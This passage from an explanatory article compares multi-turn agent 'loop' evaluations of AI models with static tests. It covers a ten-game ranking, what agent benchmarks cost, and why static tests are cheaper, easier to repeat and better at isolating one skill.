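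An overall loop score can also hide such differences. In the first release of the ten-game ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same rating. When they played each other, Opus 5 won 54 of 68 games across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, but none of the eight chess games. Sol also won more of their poker matches. To predict how a model will do in a particular loop, a tester needs a test that resembles that loop in more than the label "agentic".

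### What static tests still do better

Static tests are much cheaper. In Game Arena, a match of 100 poker hands takes about 258 model calls per player, enough to answer as many static questions. Those questions would usually have much shorter prompts, because a poker prompt includes the earlier hands. The ten-game ranking cost about $1.4 million in model calls, nearly three quarters of it for poker, even with a scheduler that skipped matches whose result was already clear.

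Ordinary agent benchmarks cost less, but the price varies widely. Kapoor and colleagues report an average of $13 to test a model on ScienceAgentBench and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on the web tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Liu later found that the leaderboard had counted some model calls twice, so some published costs are up to double the real ones. Even at half the published price, a run of Online Mind2Web would cost many times more than a run of ScienceAgentBench.

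Static tests are also easier to repeat. A tester can save the questions, the answers and a short grading program, and use them again a year later. Repeating a loop may require the same websites, software versions, simulated user and server speed. Even regrading old runs can go wrong. When Liu regraded four files of customer-support runs with newer software, the software misread the type of agent in them. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and no error stopped the program.

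A static test also isolates one skill better than a loop does. If a warehouse agent orders the wrong amount, a single call that supplies the correct stock records shows whether the model can do the calculation. A model that fails this question is unlikely to do better in the loop. If it passes, the problem lies somewhere in the other 20 turns, and the tester needs to run the loop to find it.
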